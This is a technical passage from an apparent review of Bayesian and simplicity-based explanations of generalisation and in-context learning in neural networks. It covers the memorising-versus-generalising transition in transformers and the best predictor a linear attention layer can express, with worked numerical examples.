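The Goodfire post derives a bound that does cover unfamiliar inputs. Its example is a network that learns to classify animals from outdoor pictures and then receives indoor ones. The learner in the proof is again Bayesian. It starts with a uniform prior over a finite volume $V$ of weight settings, predicts each label by averaging over them, and updates after seeing the answer. Let $f^*$ be any function that the network can compute, and let $V_\varepsilon$ be the volume of weight settings whose log-probabilities match those of $f^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ on every possible input. After $n$ examples,

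$$\text{total loss} \;\le\; \text{loss of } f^* + n\varepsilon + \log_2\frac{V}{V_\varepsilon},$$

with all losses in bits. To see why, ignore every weight setting outside $V_\varepsilon$. The remaining ones have a share $V_\varepsilon/V$ of the prior, and none of them does worse than $f^*$ by more than $\varepsilon$ per example.

The proof makes no assumption about how the inputs arise, so they can change from outdoor to indoor pictures at any point. But the weights in $V_\varepsilon$ must agree with $f^*$ on every input the learner might meet, whereas the local learning coefficient requires only a low average loss on the training distribution. The stricter condition leaves less volume and so requires more bits. Goodfire leaves open how many more bits it requires in real networks.

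The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose the one-unit network's learner sees the input 0 a million times, always with the label 1, and the true function outputs 0 for the input 1. With prior probability in place of volume, the bound is 3 bits. The learner loses 1 bit on the first example, when both labels are equally probable, and nothing on the next 999,999. When the input 1 arrives, the learner gives the correct label a probability of 1/4 and loses the other 2 bits. The earlier examples could not prevent this loss, because both remaining functions output 1 for the input 0.

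A learner that keeps updating makes this mistake only once. But many networks in use have fixed weights, and one that kept giving the correct label a probability of 1/4 would lose 2 bits every time the input 1 occurred. The bound does not apply to such a network after training stops. It guarantees that a Bayesian learner will adapt to new kinds of input with limited loss if someone supplies the correct labels, but it does not guarantee that the learner's first guesses will be good.

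It is also unclear how closely a uniform prior over weights resembles a uniform prior over programs. The post conjectures that a learner based on programs would do almost as well as one based on a network, because a program can simulate the network. The reverse is probably false for some architectures. An attempt to prove the reverse ran into difficulty even for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited memory and time, because it is hard to keep unused weights from interfering with the computation.

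### Whether gradient descent samples from the prior

These bounds describe learners that follow Bayes' rule, but ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights to lower the loss on a small random batch of examples. *MCMC* (2025) explains that this procedure looks for a single setting of the weights with low loss. A variant called Langevin dynamics adds random noise at each step to draw weights from the posterior. Random batches also make ordinary training noisy, but according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this noise would have the same effect only if it had the right strength, and that strength were the same in every direction and at every setting of the weights.

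In response, Feder and colleagues propose training several networks with Langevin dynamics and averaging their predictions. This is a practical way to approximate their Bayesian learner, but it doesn't establish what ordinary training does.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared how often training produced each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. For each problem, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random weights, stopping each run when the network made no training errors. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to all the test inputs. They estimated the posterior from a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks.

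How often gradient descent found a function was strongly correlated with that function's posterior probability, for several architectures, datasets and versions of gradient descent. Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior probability can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so the training procedure would need an enormous bias of its own to make a typical complex function more likely than a typical simple one. This argument is the best reply to the theoretical objection because it doesn't require gradient descent to sample exactly from the posterior.

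The reply works less well for functions of similar probability. Mingard and colleagues found small differences between optimisers, and changing the batch size also changed the frequencies. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated the posterior for finite-width networks, found larger differences between trained and Bayesian networks. When Lau's team trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) all gave solutions with lower local learning coefficients and better test accuracy. The distribution of the initial weights does not depend on these settings, so a prior based on it alone cannot explain these differences.

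In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues aim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, and they accept that training can add useful biases of its own. They think such biases probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4. Their evidence on small classifiers is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a large language model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

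Even if training sampled the posterior exactly, each trained network would be a single draw from it. Of many one-unit networks trained only on the input 0 with the label 1, about three quarters would output 1 for the input 1 and the rest would output 0, so none would output the posterior average of 0.75. This reference therefore predicts how often different solutions appear across training runs, and approximating the posterior predictive would require averaging many networks.

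### Networks that show no preference for simplicity

If networks generally preferred simplicity, we might expect them to prefer simple explanations in every task. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in people and networks. Each trial showed ten dots scattered around a hidden centre, and two shapes, such as a point and a line. Participants judged which shape contained the centre.

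An ideal Bayesian favours the simpler shape when the dots are equally close to both, because most positions on the line fit the dots less well than the best one. Suppose the line is 1 unit long, the dots scatter with a standard deviation of 1, and their average position is half a unit from both the point and the middle of the line. Averaged over all positions on the line, the data are only about 0.70 times as probable under the line as under the point, so the point has a probability of about 59 per cent.

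The 202 human participants favoured simpler shapes, in some cases much more than the ideal Bayesian would. Piasini's team then asked 201 other people to choose the shape closer to the middle of the dots, a task in which simplicity didn't matter, and they still favoured the simpler shapes. Networks trained on the original task showed a nearly optimal preference for simplicity, but networks trained to choose the closer shape showed almost none.

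This is evidence against the idea that networks start every task with a preference for simple explanations. But it does not refute a prior over functions, because a preference for simple functions is different from a preference for simple shapes. "Choose the closer shape" is itself a simple rule, and a network that learns it need not favour points over lines. Piasini and colleagues also trained the networks extensively with correct answers, on shapes like those in the test, so even a strong initial preference for other rules would have had little influence on the result.

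## Weighing fit against simplicity to predict which solution is learned

A preference for simple functions could explain why some regression networks behave like ridge regression early in training, even though the memorising predictor has a lower training loss, but it cannot explain why they later stop. Aaditya Singh and colleagues described such a reversal in a classification task in 2023 and called it transience. Predicting when it happens requires weighing a predictor's simplicity against how well it fits the training data.

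Wurgaft and colleagues do this by treating training itself as Bayesian inference with two hypotheses, the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$. They model the network's forecast as

$$h(y|x) = w\,M(y|x) + (1-w)\,G(y|x),$$

where $w$ is the posterior probability of $M$ given the training data. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the predictor that knows only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins forecasts 0.80, and the one that allows every coin forecasts 0.55. A network with $w = 0.4$ would forecast 0.65. The weight changes during training but is the same for every context. Wurgaft and colleagues call the model hierarchical because $M$ and $G$ are already averages over tasks. Bayes' rule applies to the tasks within each context, and again to the two predictors over the course of training.

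### The log-odds of memorising

The odds of $M$ over $G$ depend on how well each fits the training data and on how probable each was beforehand. Let $\Delta L$ be the cross-entropy loss of $G$ minus that of $M$, averaged over sequences from the training tasks. Then $n$ sequences raise the log-odds of $M$ by $n\,\Delta L$.

An ideal learner would count every sequence in full, but networks learn more slowly. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's loss approaches its final value along a power law, with an excess of $A/N^{\alpha}$ after $N$ training steps. Adding up this excess over the steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. They divide this total by the loss of an ideal predictor and take the result, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, as the number of steps an ideal learner would have needed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence.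 This argument is rough. Since $\gamma$ contains a predictor's loss, it should differ between $M$ and $G$ and change with the number of tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues treat it as one constant.

For the prior, they give a predictor with a complexity of $C$ bits a probability proportional to $2^{-C^{\beta}}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is the prior that the coding theorem suggests. The exponent allows for the difference between describing a predictor as a program and implementing it in a transformer. Putting fit and prior together, the log-odds for $D$ tasks are

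$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta C(D), \qquad \Delta C = \ln 2\,\big(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\big),$$

and the weight is $w = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the Kolmogorov complexity $C$ by compressing files. They wrote each predictor as a short Python program, removed the comments, and attached any data it needed. They then compressed the result with four standard compression programs and kept the smallest size. Unlike the file for $G$, the file for $M$ has to include all the training tasks, so it grows with their number. They left out the software library that both programs use because it would add the same amount to each. They acknowledge that some of the library's operations may be much easier for a transformer than others, which file size doesn't reflect.

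Three numbers remain unknown. $\alpha$ sets how quickly evidence loses value, $\beta$ sets how strongly complexity counts, and $\gamma$ sets how much evidence a given amount of training provides. Wurgaft and colleagues choose the values that best match the network's forecasts.

### When memorising takes over

The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta = 0$, which happens after

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

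steps. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity gap $\Delta C$ while $\Delta L$ stays the same quadruples the time at which memorising takes over. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\Delta L = 0.1$ and $\Delta C = 20$. Then $\eta = 0.1\sqrt{N} - 20$, and the predictors draw level after 40,000 steps. With $\Delta C = 40$, they draw level after 160,000.

In this example, $w$ is about 0.00005 after 10,000 steps, 0.27 after 36,100 and 0.73 after 44,100. The network would therefore look like a pure generaliser for most of the time before the switch, although evidence for memorising accumulates from the first step.

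More tasks delay the switch in two ways. They enlarge the table that $M$ has to store, which raises $\Delta C$, and they bring $M$ closer to $G$ on the training tasks, which lowers $\Delta L$. Halving $\Delta L$ has the same effect on $N^*$ as doubling $\Delta C$. (Doubling the number of tasks does not necessarily double $\Delta C$, because of the exponent $\beta$.)

### How well the formula fits

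Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and classification. In the classification task, each training item is a vector with a fixed label of 0 or 1. The network receives a sequence of noisy items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of those items, and has to output its label. The memorising predictor matches this last item to a training item and outputs that item's label, without using the sequence. The generalising predictor copies the labels of similar items in the sequence, so it also works for items that never occurred in training.

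For each of 72 combinations of task, context length, number of dimensions and network width, they trained 11 networks on different numbers of tasks and recorded the networks' forecasts at many points in training. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 80 per cent of the results for each combination and kept the rest to check the formula. The formula closely matched the networks' forecasts, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns.

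That is impressive for three parameters, since fitting a separate weight for each combination of task number and training time would often take more than 900. But the held-out results come from the same grid of task numbers and training times as the fitted ones, so this test is much easier than predicting a new kind of task. A rank correlation also measures only whether the forecasts come in the right order. Wurgaft and colleagues report even higher correlations, of 0.98 to 0.99, between $w$ and the networks' relative distance from the two predictors. These are not independent evidence, because the relative distance is roughly the weight that best describes the forecasts.

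The formula doesn't apply at the start of training, when it would imply that an untrained network already generalises perfectly, so they left out the results before a threshold set by a rule of thumb. They also multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in three classification conditions, where the networks memorised small numbers of items more readily than the file sizes implied. The fit was then good, though the formula still gave memorising too little weight in some cases.

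Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether all three parameters were necessary by removing them one at a time, and each removal made the fit worse. The formula penalised complexity far too heavily without $\beta$, and predicted that memorising would take over much too soon without $\alpha$. The need for $\alpha$ matters for the claim that networks learn rationally, because an ideal Bayesian would have no reason to discount its evidence in this way. They therefore conclude only that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a simplicity bias and inefficient use of data.

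They also tested three predictions of the formula on urns. As predicted, the relative distance followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, although some curves levelled off before reaching full memorisation. The behaviour also changed fastest where $\eta$ was near zero, as the formula predicts. The third prediction was that the time to the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. It did, but the two longest times departed from the predicted values. The fitted $\beta$ was lower for networks with wider internal layers, which is consistent with their stronger tendency to memorise. The formula can therefore describe the effect of width, but it did not predict it, because they fitted $\beta$ separately for each width.

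All the fitted forecasts are for sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending the model to sequences outside this distribution for future work. The formula also implies forecasts for new tasks, since $w$ does not depend on the context, but $M$ and $G$ usually differ more there, so the same error in $w$ produces a larger error in the forecast. In the one-dimensional regression example with tasks $+1$ and $-1$, the mean squared difference between the predictors' estimates is about 0.13 on the training tasks and 0.23 on new ones, so the same error in $w$ would cause nearly twice the squared error in the estimate on a new task.

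### Measuring complexity in the network itself

File size says nothing about the architecture. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ instead, which measures how much room a solution has among the network's weights. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ samples, singular learning theory gives the log-odds of memorising as approximately

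$$n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\log n,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the loss of the generalising solution minus that of the memorising one, and $\Delta\lambda$ is how much higher the coefficient of the memorising solution is. Both formulas subtract complexity from fit, but they differ in how the balance changes. If $\Delta\ell = 0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda = 20$, memorising takes over after about 19,800 samples. Doubling $\Delta\lambda$ moves this to about 42,600, slightly more than twice as many, where the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues with $\alpha = 0.5$ would require four times as many.

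Carroll and colleagues therefore expect three kinds of behaviour, depending on the number of tasks. With few tasks, the memorising solution should have lower loss and complexity than ridge regression, so the network should learn it directly. With an intermediate number, the memorising solution should be more accurate but more complex, so the network should first approach ridge regression and later move away from it. With many tasks, the memorising solution should be only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the network should still be near ridge regression when training ends.

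Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on regression tasks of eight numbers and found all three outcomes. With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended close to the memorising predictor, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. They also recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and calculated the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the two optimal predictors, although the calculation used neither of them. As the number of tasks rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths along this direction bent further towards ridge regression. This supports the view that ridge regression influences how networks develop even when they do not end close to it.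 However, the two leading directions account for only 27.5 per cent of the variation, so they do not capture much of what changed during training.

The measurements of complexity give more mixed support. The coefficient depends on the architecture, so Carroll and colleagues could estimate it only for solutions that their networks had reached. For memorising networks, it rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transience begins, as expected. But above 32 tasks it stopped rising, although the networks had more tasks to store. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly achieve the memorising solution. No network memorised 1,000 tasks, so they could not estimate how complex that solution would be or calculate when it should take over.

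According to the formula, a network must eventually adopt the more accurate solution, however complex it is, but the networks above the threshold kept using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest several reasons, including limited capacity, too little training, and a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but they could not decide between them. Their trade-off also doesn't cover the reverse change, known as grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later finds a simpler rule that fits them equally well. They think the smaller terms omitted from the formula might explain it.

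### Simplicity within a context

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) connects simplicity with the training loss. If a sender and a receiver use the same predictor, the most efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome to which the predictor gives probability $p$, so the whole sequence takes as many bits as the sum of the prediction losses. Training a network to predict the next item therefore trains it to compress sequences.

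For the fair bag of 0.3 and 0.6 coins, the forecasts for the outcomes heads, heads, tails are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.46, and the message takes 3.27 bits. Someone who knew it was the 0.6 coin would need only 2.80 bits. The extra half a bit comes from having to work out which coin it is. If every coin were possible, the message would take 3.58 bits because there would be more to work out. The loss includes both the errors of the model the network infers from the context and the extra bits needed to infer it. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training on next-item prediction minimises error and complexity together.

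As a control, they trained transformers to reproduce labels that were already in the context, which rewards fitting the examples but not predicting new ones. On regression, sine curves and a code-breaking game, these networks did worse than ordinary ones on new points when the context was short, and equally well when it was long. Given 15 examples from noisy lines and cubic curves, the control networks fitted needlessly complicated polynomials. Training to predict new examples doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar tasks, though. The language model GPT-4 did worse at the code-breaking game than a rule based only on how often each answer had occurred.

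Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work as reaching a conclusion similar to their own, but Elmoznino and colleagues consider the complexity of the model that a network infers from each context, while Wurgaft and colleagues consider that of the predictor the network acquires in training. On the training tasks, $M$ compresses better than $G$, so the next-item loss alone would not lead a network to generalise. The two views can be reconciled by counting the predictor itself as part of the message, since the table of tasks in $M$ then adds to the message's length. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete message has to include the predictor, but in training they rely on a variety of datasets to prevent it from memorising any one of them.

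### Deriving the switch from the size of the corpus

Cagnetta and Christensen call the model of Wurgaft and colleagues phenomenological, because it assumes a power law and a simplicity bias and then fits parameters to the networks. They analyse the urn task as a model of text, with $K$ words, $D$ random topics and $N$ documents of $T$ words each. They use only these four numbers to calculate how much data each predictor requires.

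They start with the finite-corpus learner, a Bayesian that has to infer the topics from the documents. Its total excess loss on a new document equals the information that document provides about the topics. The topics have $D(K-1)$ free probabilities, and $N$ documents determine each one to a precision proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which corresponds to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log N$ of information. The whole corpus therefore provides about $\tfrac{1}{2}D(K-1)\log N$, and one more document adds $D(K-1)/(2N)$. Dividing by the document's $T$ words gives the excess loss per word stated earlier, $D(K-1)/(2NT)$, or roughly $DK/(2NT)$.

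So the learner comes close to $M$ only when the number of words in the corpus, $NT$, is much larger than $DK$. When the two are equal, the formula gives an excess of about 0.5 nats. With 32 words, guessing uniformly is only 0.41 nats worse than knowing the topic, so the formula cannot be accurate at this corpus size, and the learner still has most of the topics to learn.

The derivation also requires documents long enough to distinguish the topics. If each document were a single toss, a bag of 0.2 and 0.8 coins would be indistinguishable from a bag of fair ones, however many documents there were. Five words per document are enough for up to $K(K+1)/2$ topics.

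The generalising predictor needs less data, because its forecast for each word is simply proportional to that word's count plus one. Cagnetta and Christensen consider a learner that has to discover this rule by fitting a linear map from the $K$ counts to the $K$ forecasts. The map has about $K^2$ parameters, so by the same reasoning its excess loss is $K^2/(2NT)$, however many topics there are. The rule becomes useful once this error is smaller than its advantage $g$ over a uniform guess, which requires about

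$$N_{\text{early}} = \frac{K^2}{2Tg}$$

documents. For 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, $g$ is about 0.23, and $N_{\text{early}}$ comes to about 17 documents. Memorising requires more than $DK/T = 128$. In between, the network should apply the same rule to new topics as to the training topics. This early phase exists only if $D$ is much larger than $K/(2g)$, or about 70 topics in this example.

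The two calculations describe different learners. The Bayesian learner is given the distribution the topics were drawn from, so it would use the add-one rule before seeing any documents. The early phase comes from a learner that has to find the rule, and Cagnetta and Christensen chose the family of linear maps because it contains that rule. They state that they have not proved this argument applies to a trained transformer. Their theory therefore still assumes that networks learn simpler solutions more easily, but they measure simplicity by counting parameters instead of compressing files.

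### Agreement with transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on corpora of many sizes, with different values of $K$, $D$ and $T$. When they plotted the loss on the training topics against $NT/DK$, the curves for different conditions coincided. For large corpora, the excess loss shrank in proportion to $DK/NT$, as it does for the Bayesian learner. The loss on new topics first fell and then rose steeply at about $NT = DK$. The early fall did not depend on the number of topics, and its curves coincided when the number of documents was divided by $K^2/g$, allowing for document length. These results did not require fitting parameters to the networks.

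The transformers needed, just as the ideal learner does, a corpus that grows in proportion to $D$ to learn the topics. This scaling could easily have been different, since a classical method that reconstructs the topics from how often pairs of words occur together needs a corpus that grows with the square of $D$.

But the test of the theory was easier than its lack of fitted parameters suggests. For each condition, Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the network width, batch size, learning rate and length of training that gave the lowest loss on new documents about the training topics, and they stopped each run at its best point. Their results therefore show what a carefully tuned transformer can learn from a given corpus, not how a network with fixed settings behaves throughout training. They also compared average losses, which can be equal even when two predictors disagree on particular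 contexts, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues compared individual forecasts.

### The finite-corpus learner as a third reference

Because the finite-corpus learner moves from $G$ to $M$ as documents accumulate, it may look like another name for the weighted average of the two. A coin example shows the difference. Suppose the corpus contains 20 tosses of a 0.8 coin, of which 16 are heads, and the current context contains 7 heads in 10 tosses of the same coin. To keep the sum short, suppose also that the learner knows which coin each toss came from. It then adds the tosses together and applies the add-one rule:

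$$\frac{16 + 7 + 1}{20 + 10 + 2} = 0.75.$$

$G$ does not use the corpus and forecasts 0.67, while $M$ forecasts 0.80. The result equals a weighted average with $w = 0.625$. After 100 tosses in the context, the corresponding weight is only 0.16, because the context provides much more evidence than the corpus. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, $w$ is the same at every context length.

The corpus may also be misleading. If only 12 of its 20 tosses were heads, the learner would forecast 0.625, which is lower than both $G$ and $M$, so no weighted average of the two could match it. An experimenter could look for such forecasts in networks trained on small corpora.

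With large corpora, the two accounts disagree about what delays memorisation. Cagnetta and Christensen attribute the delay to a shortage of data, and in their account the corpus required grows in proportion to the number of topics. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute it to the network's bias against complex solutions, and in theirs the training time required grows faster than the number of tasks. These growth rates don't directly contradict each other, because $N$ counts distinct documents in the first account and training steps in the second.

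A shortage of data probably cannot explain the delays that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. They generated 64 new sequences at every training step. With 256 urns, 8 kinds of ball and 128 draws per sequence, $NT$ reaches $DK$ after 16 sequences, a quarter of the first step. After 100,000 steps, the finite-corpus learner would have an excess loss of about one millionth, so the learner would be practically identical to $M$. Yet they extended training to two million steps to obtain the switch with this many urns. Something in the training procedure must have slowed their networks down, and although $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the slowdown, they do not explain what caused it.

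Applying the same count loosely to regression gives a similar answer for the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. Their 32,768 tasks contain about 260,000 numbers to learn, and the network saw about two billion noisy outputs, roughly 7,800 for every number. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generalisation must give way to memorisation as the corpus grows, unless something limits the network or its training. A network that stays close to ridge regression with this much data must therefore be limited in one of those ways. Cagnetta and Christensen leave the course of training as an open problem. Solving it would show whether the slowness that Wurgaft and colleagues measured comes from the data or from gradient descent.

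## The best predictor an architecture can express

A network may stay close to ridge regression however much data it gets, because no setting of its weights computes the memorising predictor. In that case, it is fairer to compare the network with the best predictor its architecture can express than with the memorising predictor.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the expressible class, the set of predictors that the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. The constrained optimum, introduced earlier, is then

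$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim p}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big].$$

The best predictor an architecture can express depends on the reference distribution $p$ but not on training. Training may be unable to find it, and even if training usually finds it, a particular run may not.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian proposed a similar standard for artificial agents. A chess program that reasons perfectly would choose the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program its architecture can run would do better in the same environment. The standard applies to whole programs rather than to single moves, because a designer can choose a program but cannot choose the best move separately in every position.

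### The best line through a curve

With squared error, the best unrestricted predictor outputs $m(x)$, the mean of $y$ given $x$, for every input with nonzero probability, however rare. If no predictor in the class equals $m$, even the best one differs from $m$ on some inputs, and how common each input is determines where those differences add least to the average squared error. The coin predictor that had to give the same forecast after a head and after a tail is an example.

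Suppose that $y = x^2$ exactly and the architecture can only compute straight lines. The best line then depends on the training inputs.

| Training inputs | Best line | Output at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | $x - 1/6$ | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| 90% from 0 to 1, 10% from 1 to 2 | $1.62x - 0.44$ | 1.18 | 4.41 |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | $2x - 2/3$ | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| (True value) | $x^2$ | 1 | 9 |

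The distributions in the second and third rows cover the same range and differ only in how often each part of it occurs. An unrestricted predictor would learn $x^2$ between 0 and 2 from either. If the architecture could also compute parabolas, the constrained optimum would be $x^2$ in all three cases, and the weighting of the inputs would not matter.

None of these distributions gives any probability to the input 3, so the unrestricted optimum is undefined there. The constrained optimum is defined there because a line's values between 0 and 1 determine its values everywhere. If training finds the best line, a network limited to lines and trained on inputs from 0 to 1 will output 2.83 for the input 3 instead of 9. We can therefore predict this specific mistake before testing the network.

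### One layer of linear attention

Real architectures rarely have such a simple class, but researchers have worked out the constrained optimum for a simplified transformer that uses linear attention. A standard attention layer compares the query with each earlier item and uses softmax to convert the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. It then takes a weighted sum of information from the items. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the comparisons directly as weights.

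Given a regression context, one such layer can compute only sums of products of the examples' entries, multiplied by the query. Ridge regression, the unrestricted optimum, also requires the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$. No sum of this kind reproduces that inverse, so the layer cannot express the optimum.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, identified the best member of the class. They drew both the inputs and the tasks from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and drew a new task for each sequence. The optimal layer estimates the task vector as

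$$\hat{w} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is a constant. This is also what one step of gradient descent gives if it starts from $w = 0$ and tries to reduce the squared error on the context, with $\eta$ as the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed. The step describes how its estimate depends on the examples.

The proof shows that the layer's expected loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between its estimate of $w$ and that of ridge regression. The best layer the architecture allows is therefore the one that most closely approximates ridge regression. Since the inputs and tasks have no preferred direction, the best approximation has none either, which leaves only the number $\eta$ to choose.

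With one-dimensional tasks we can calculate it. Let $s = \sum x_i y_i$, and let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$. Minimising the average of $(\eta s - w)^2$ gives

$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[ws]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{n}{n^2 + 2n + \sigma^2 n} = \frac{1}{n + 2 + \sigma^2}.$$

For ten examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the layer divides $s$ by 12.25 in every context. Ridge regression divides it by $\sum x_i^2 + 0.25$, which depends on the examples. Suppose the true task is $w = 1$ and the noise happens to cancel out, so that $s = \sum x_i^2$. The estimates are as follows.

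| Sum of squared inputs | Ridge regression | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 10 (the average) | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 40 (average inputs, doubled) | 0.99 | 3.27 |

Sums of 6 and 14 are common in training. The layer has to use the same divisor for both, so it underestimates $w$ when the sum is 6 and overestimates it when the sum is 14. Averaged over all contexts, its squared error in estimating $w$ is about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for ridge. No setting of the layer's weights would do better, so a trained layer with an error of 0.18 is optimal for its architecture, even though its error is six times that of the Bayesian predictor.

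The dependence on input weighting is easier to see when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the optimum for this case when there is no noise. It is still one gradient step, but the layer also multiplies each direction by its own factor, which is called preconditioning. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, the factor is

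$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

For two directions with variances 4 and 1, the factors are about 0.20 and 0.63 with ten examples, and they approach 0.25 and 1 as the context gets longer. Ridge regression has no such factors and is optimal for these tasks whatever the input variances, while the best single layer depends on those variances.

The choice of tasks can have surprisingly little effect on the best layer. Mahankali and colleagues also considered nonlinear tasks, including functions computed by random neural networks of any depth. As long as neither rotating the inputs nor reversing the sign of the outputs changes the distribution of functions, the best layer still performs one step of gradient descent for linear regression, perhaps with a different $\eta$. The unrestricted optimum would be very different for many of these task families, so the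 fact that a layer performs one gradient step is weak evidence about which family it was trained on.

These results concern the best setting of the weights, which training might not reach. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the constrained optimum when it has an unlimited supply of tasks and suitable starting weights, even though the loss is not convex. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had already found in experiments in 2022 that trained single layers behave like one gradient step. Theory and experiment therefore agree about what this layer can express, what is optimal and what training finds.

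### What the restricted optimum predicts when the inputs change

Zhang and colleagues used the formula for the trained layer to work out how the layer responds to data unlike its training data. In long contexts, it still predicts well on new tasks and unusual queries. The derivation holds for any $w$, however improbable in training, and when the outputs are not linear in the inputs, the layer approximates the best linear fit. In a short context, though, the prediction is zero if the query is orthogonal to all the examples.

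Multiplying all inputs by $c$, by contrast, makes the layer's prediction in a long context about $c^2$ times the correct answer, so doubling the inputs makes it about four times the correct answer. In the ten-example case above, the estimate of 3.27 is four times the usual 0.82. Ordinary least squares, which fits $w$ to the context without ridge's pull towards zero, gives the right answer at any scale, and ridge does too when there are many examples. Rescaling the inputs therefore distinguishes the constrained optimum from the Bayesian predictor much more sharply than typical training data do.

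Training on a variety of scales does not solve the problem for a single layer. Zhang and colleagues gave every training context its own input variances, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and found that the average prediction was one third of the true answer. The weighting of inputs explains why. In one dimension, suppose the context is long and its inputs have variance $\lambda$. The layer outputs $a\lambda$ times the correct answer for some constant $a$, and training minimises the average of $\lambda(a\lambda - 1)^2$. The factor $\lambda$ is there because larger inputs produce larger outputs, and hence larger errors. The minimum is at

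$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} = \frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The layer is thus correct when $\lambda = 3$, but at the average value, $\lambda = 1$, it gives a third of the right answer. It gives up accuracy in ordinary contexts to avoid very large errors in the uncommon ones where the inputs are large.

A more expressive architecture should need this compromise less. Larger networks do avoid the single layer's exact limits, but they keep some of its weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested transformers with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on tasks of 20 numbers. A network trained with a fixed input distribution coped with random variances but failed when they were scaled up by a factor of 4 or 9. Training on random variances helped, though the network still did not match least squares at a factor of 9. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning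 Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) likewise reports that varying the inputs' variances during training made transformers better at handling such changes.

In the GPT-2 experiments, errors also rose sharply when a context was longer than any in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect the weights that encode an item's position, because training never updates those for positions that never occur. If they are right, many settings of the weights have the same training loss and differ only on longer contexts. The constrained optimum is then not unique, so it gives no definite prediction for those contexts. The optimum among straight lines did give a definite prediction, because that class is so rigid.

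A single layer of linear attention is rigid in this respect too. A layer trained on contexts of ten examples keeps the same $\eta$ in longer ones, except that the version of Zhang and colleagues averages over the examples instead of adding them up. With unlimited examples, that version would settle on 0.82 in the example above, where the true task is 1, because it keeps the error it acquired from short contexts in training.

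### An architecture that cannot memorise

Raventós and colleagues reused the same limited set of tasks throughout training. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) worked out what linear attention does in this setting. They let the length $d$ of the task vectors grow without limit, with the number of tasks $D$ and the length of the contexts growing in proportion to it. The number of training sequences grows as $d^2$, because the layer has about that many weights to learn. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree with the resulting formulas.

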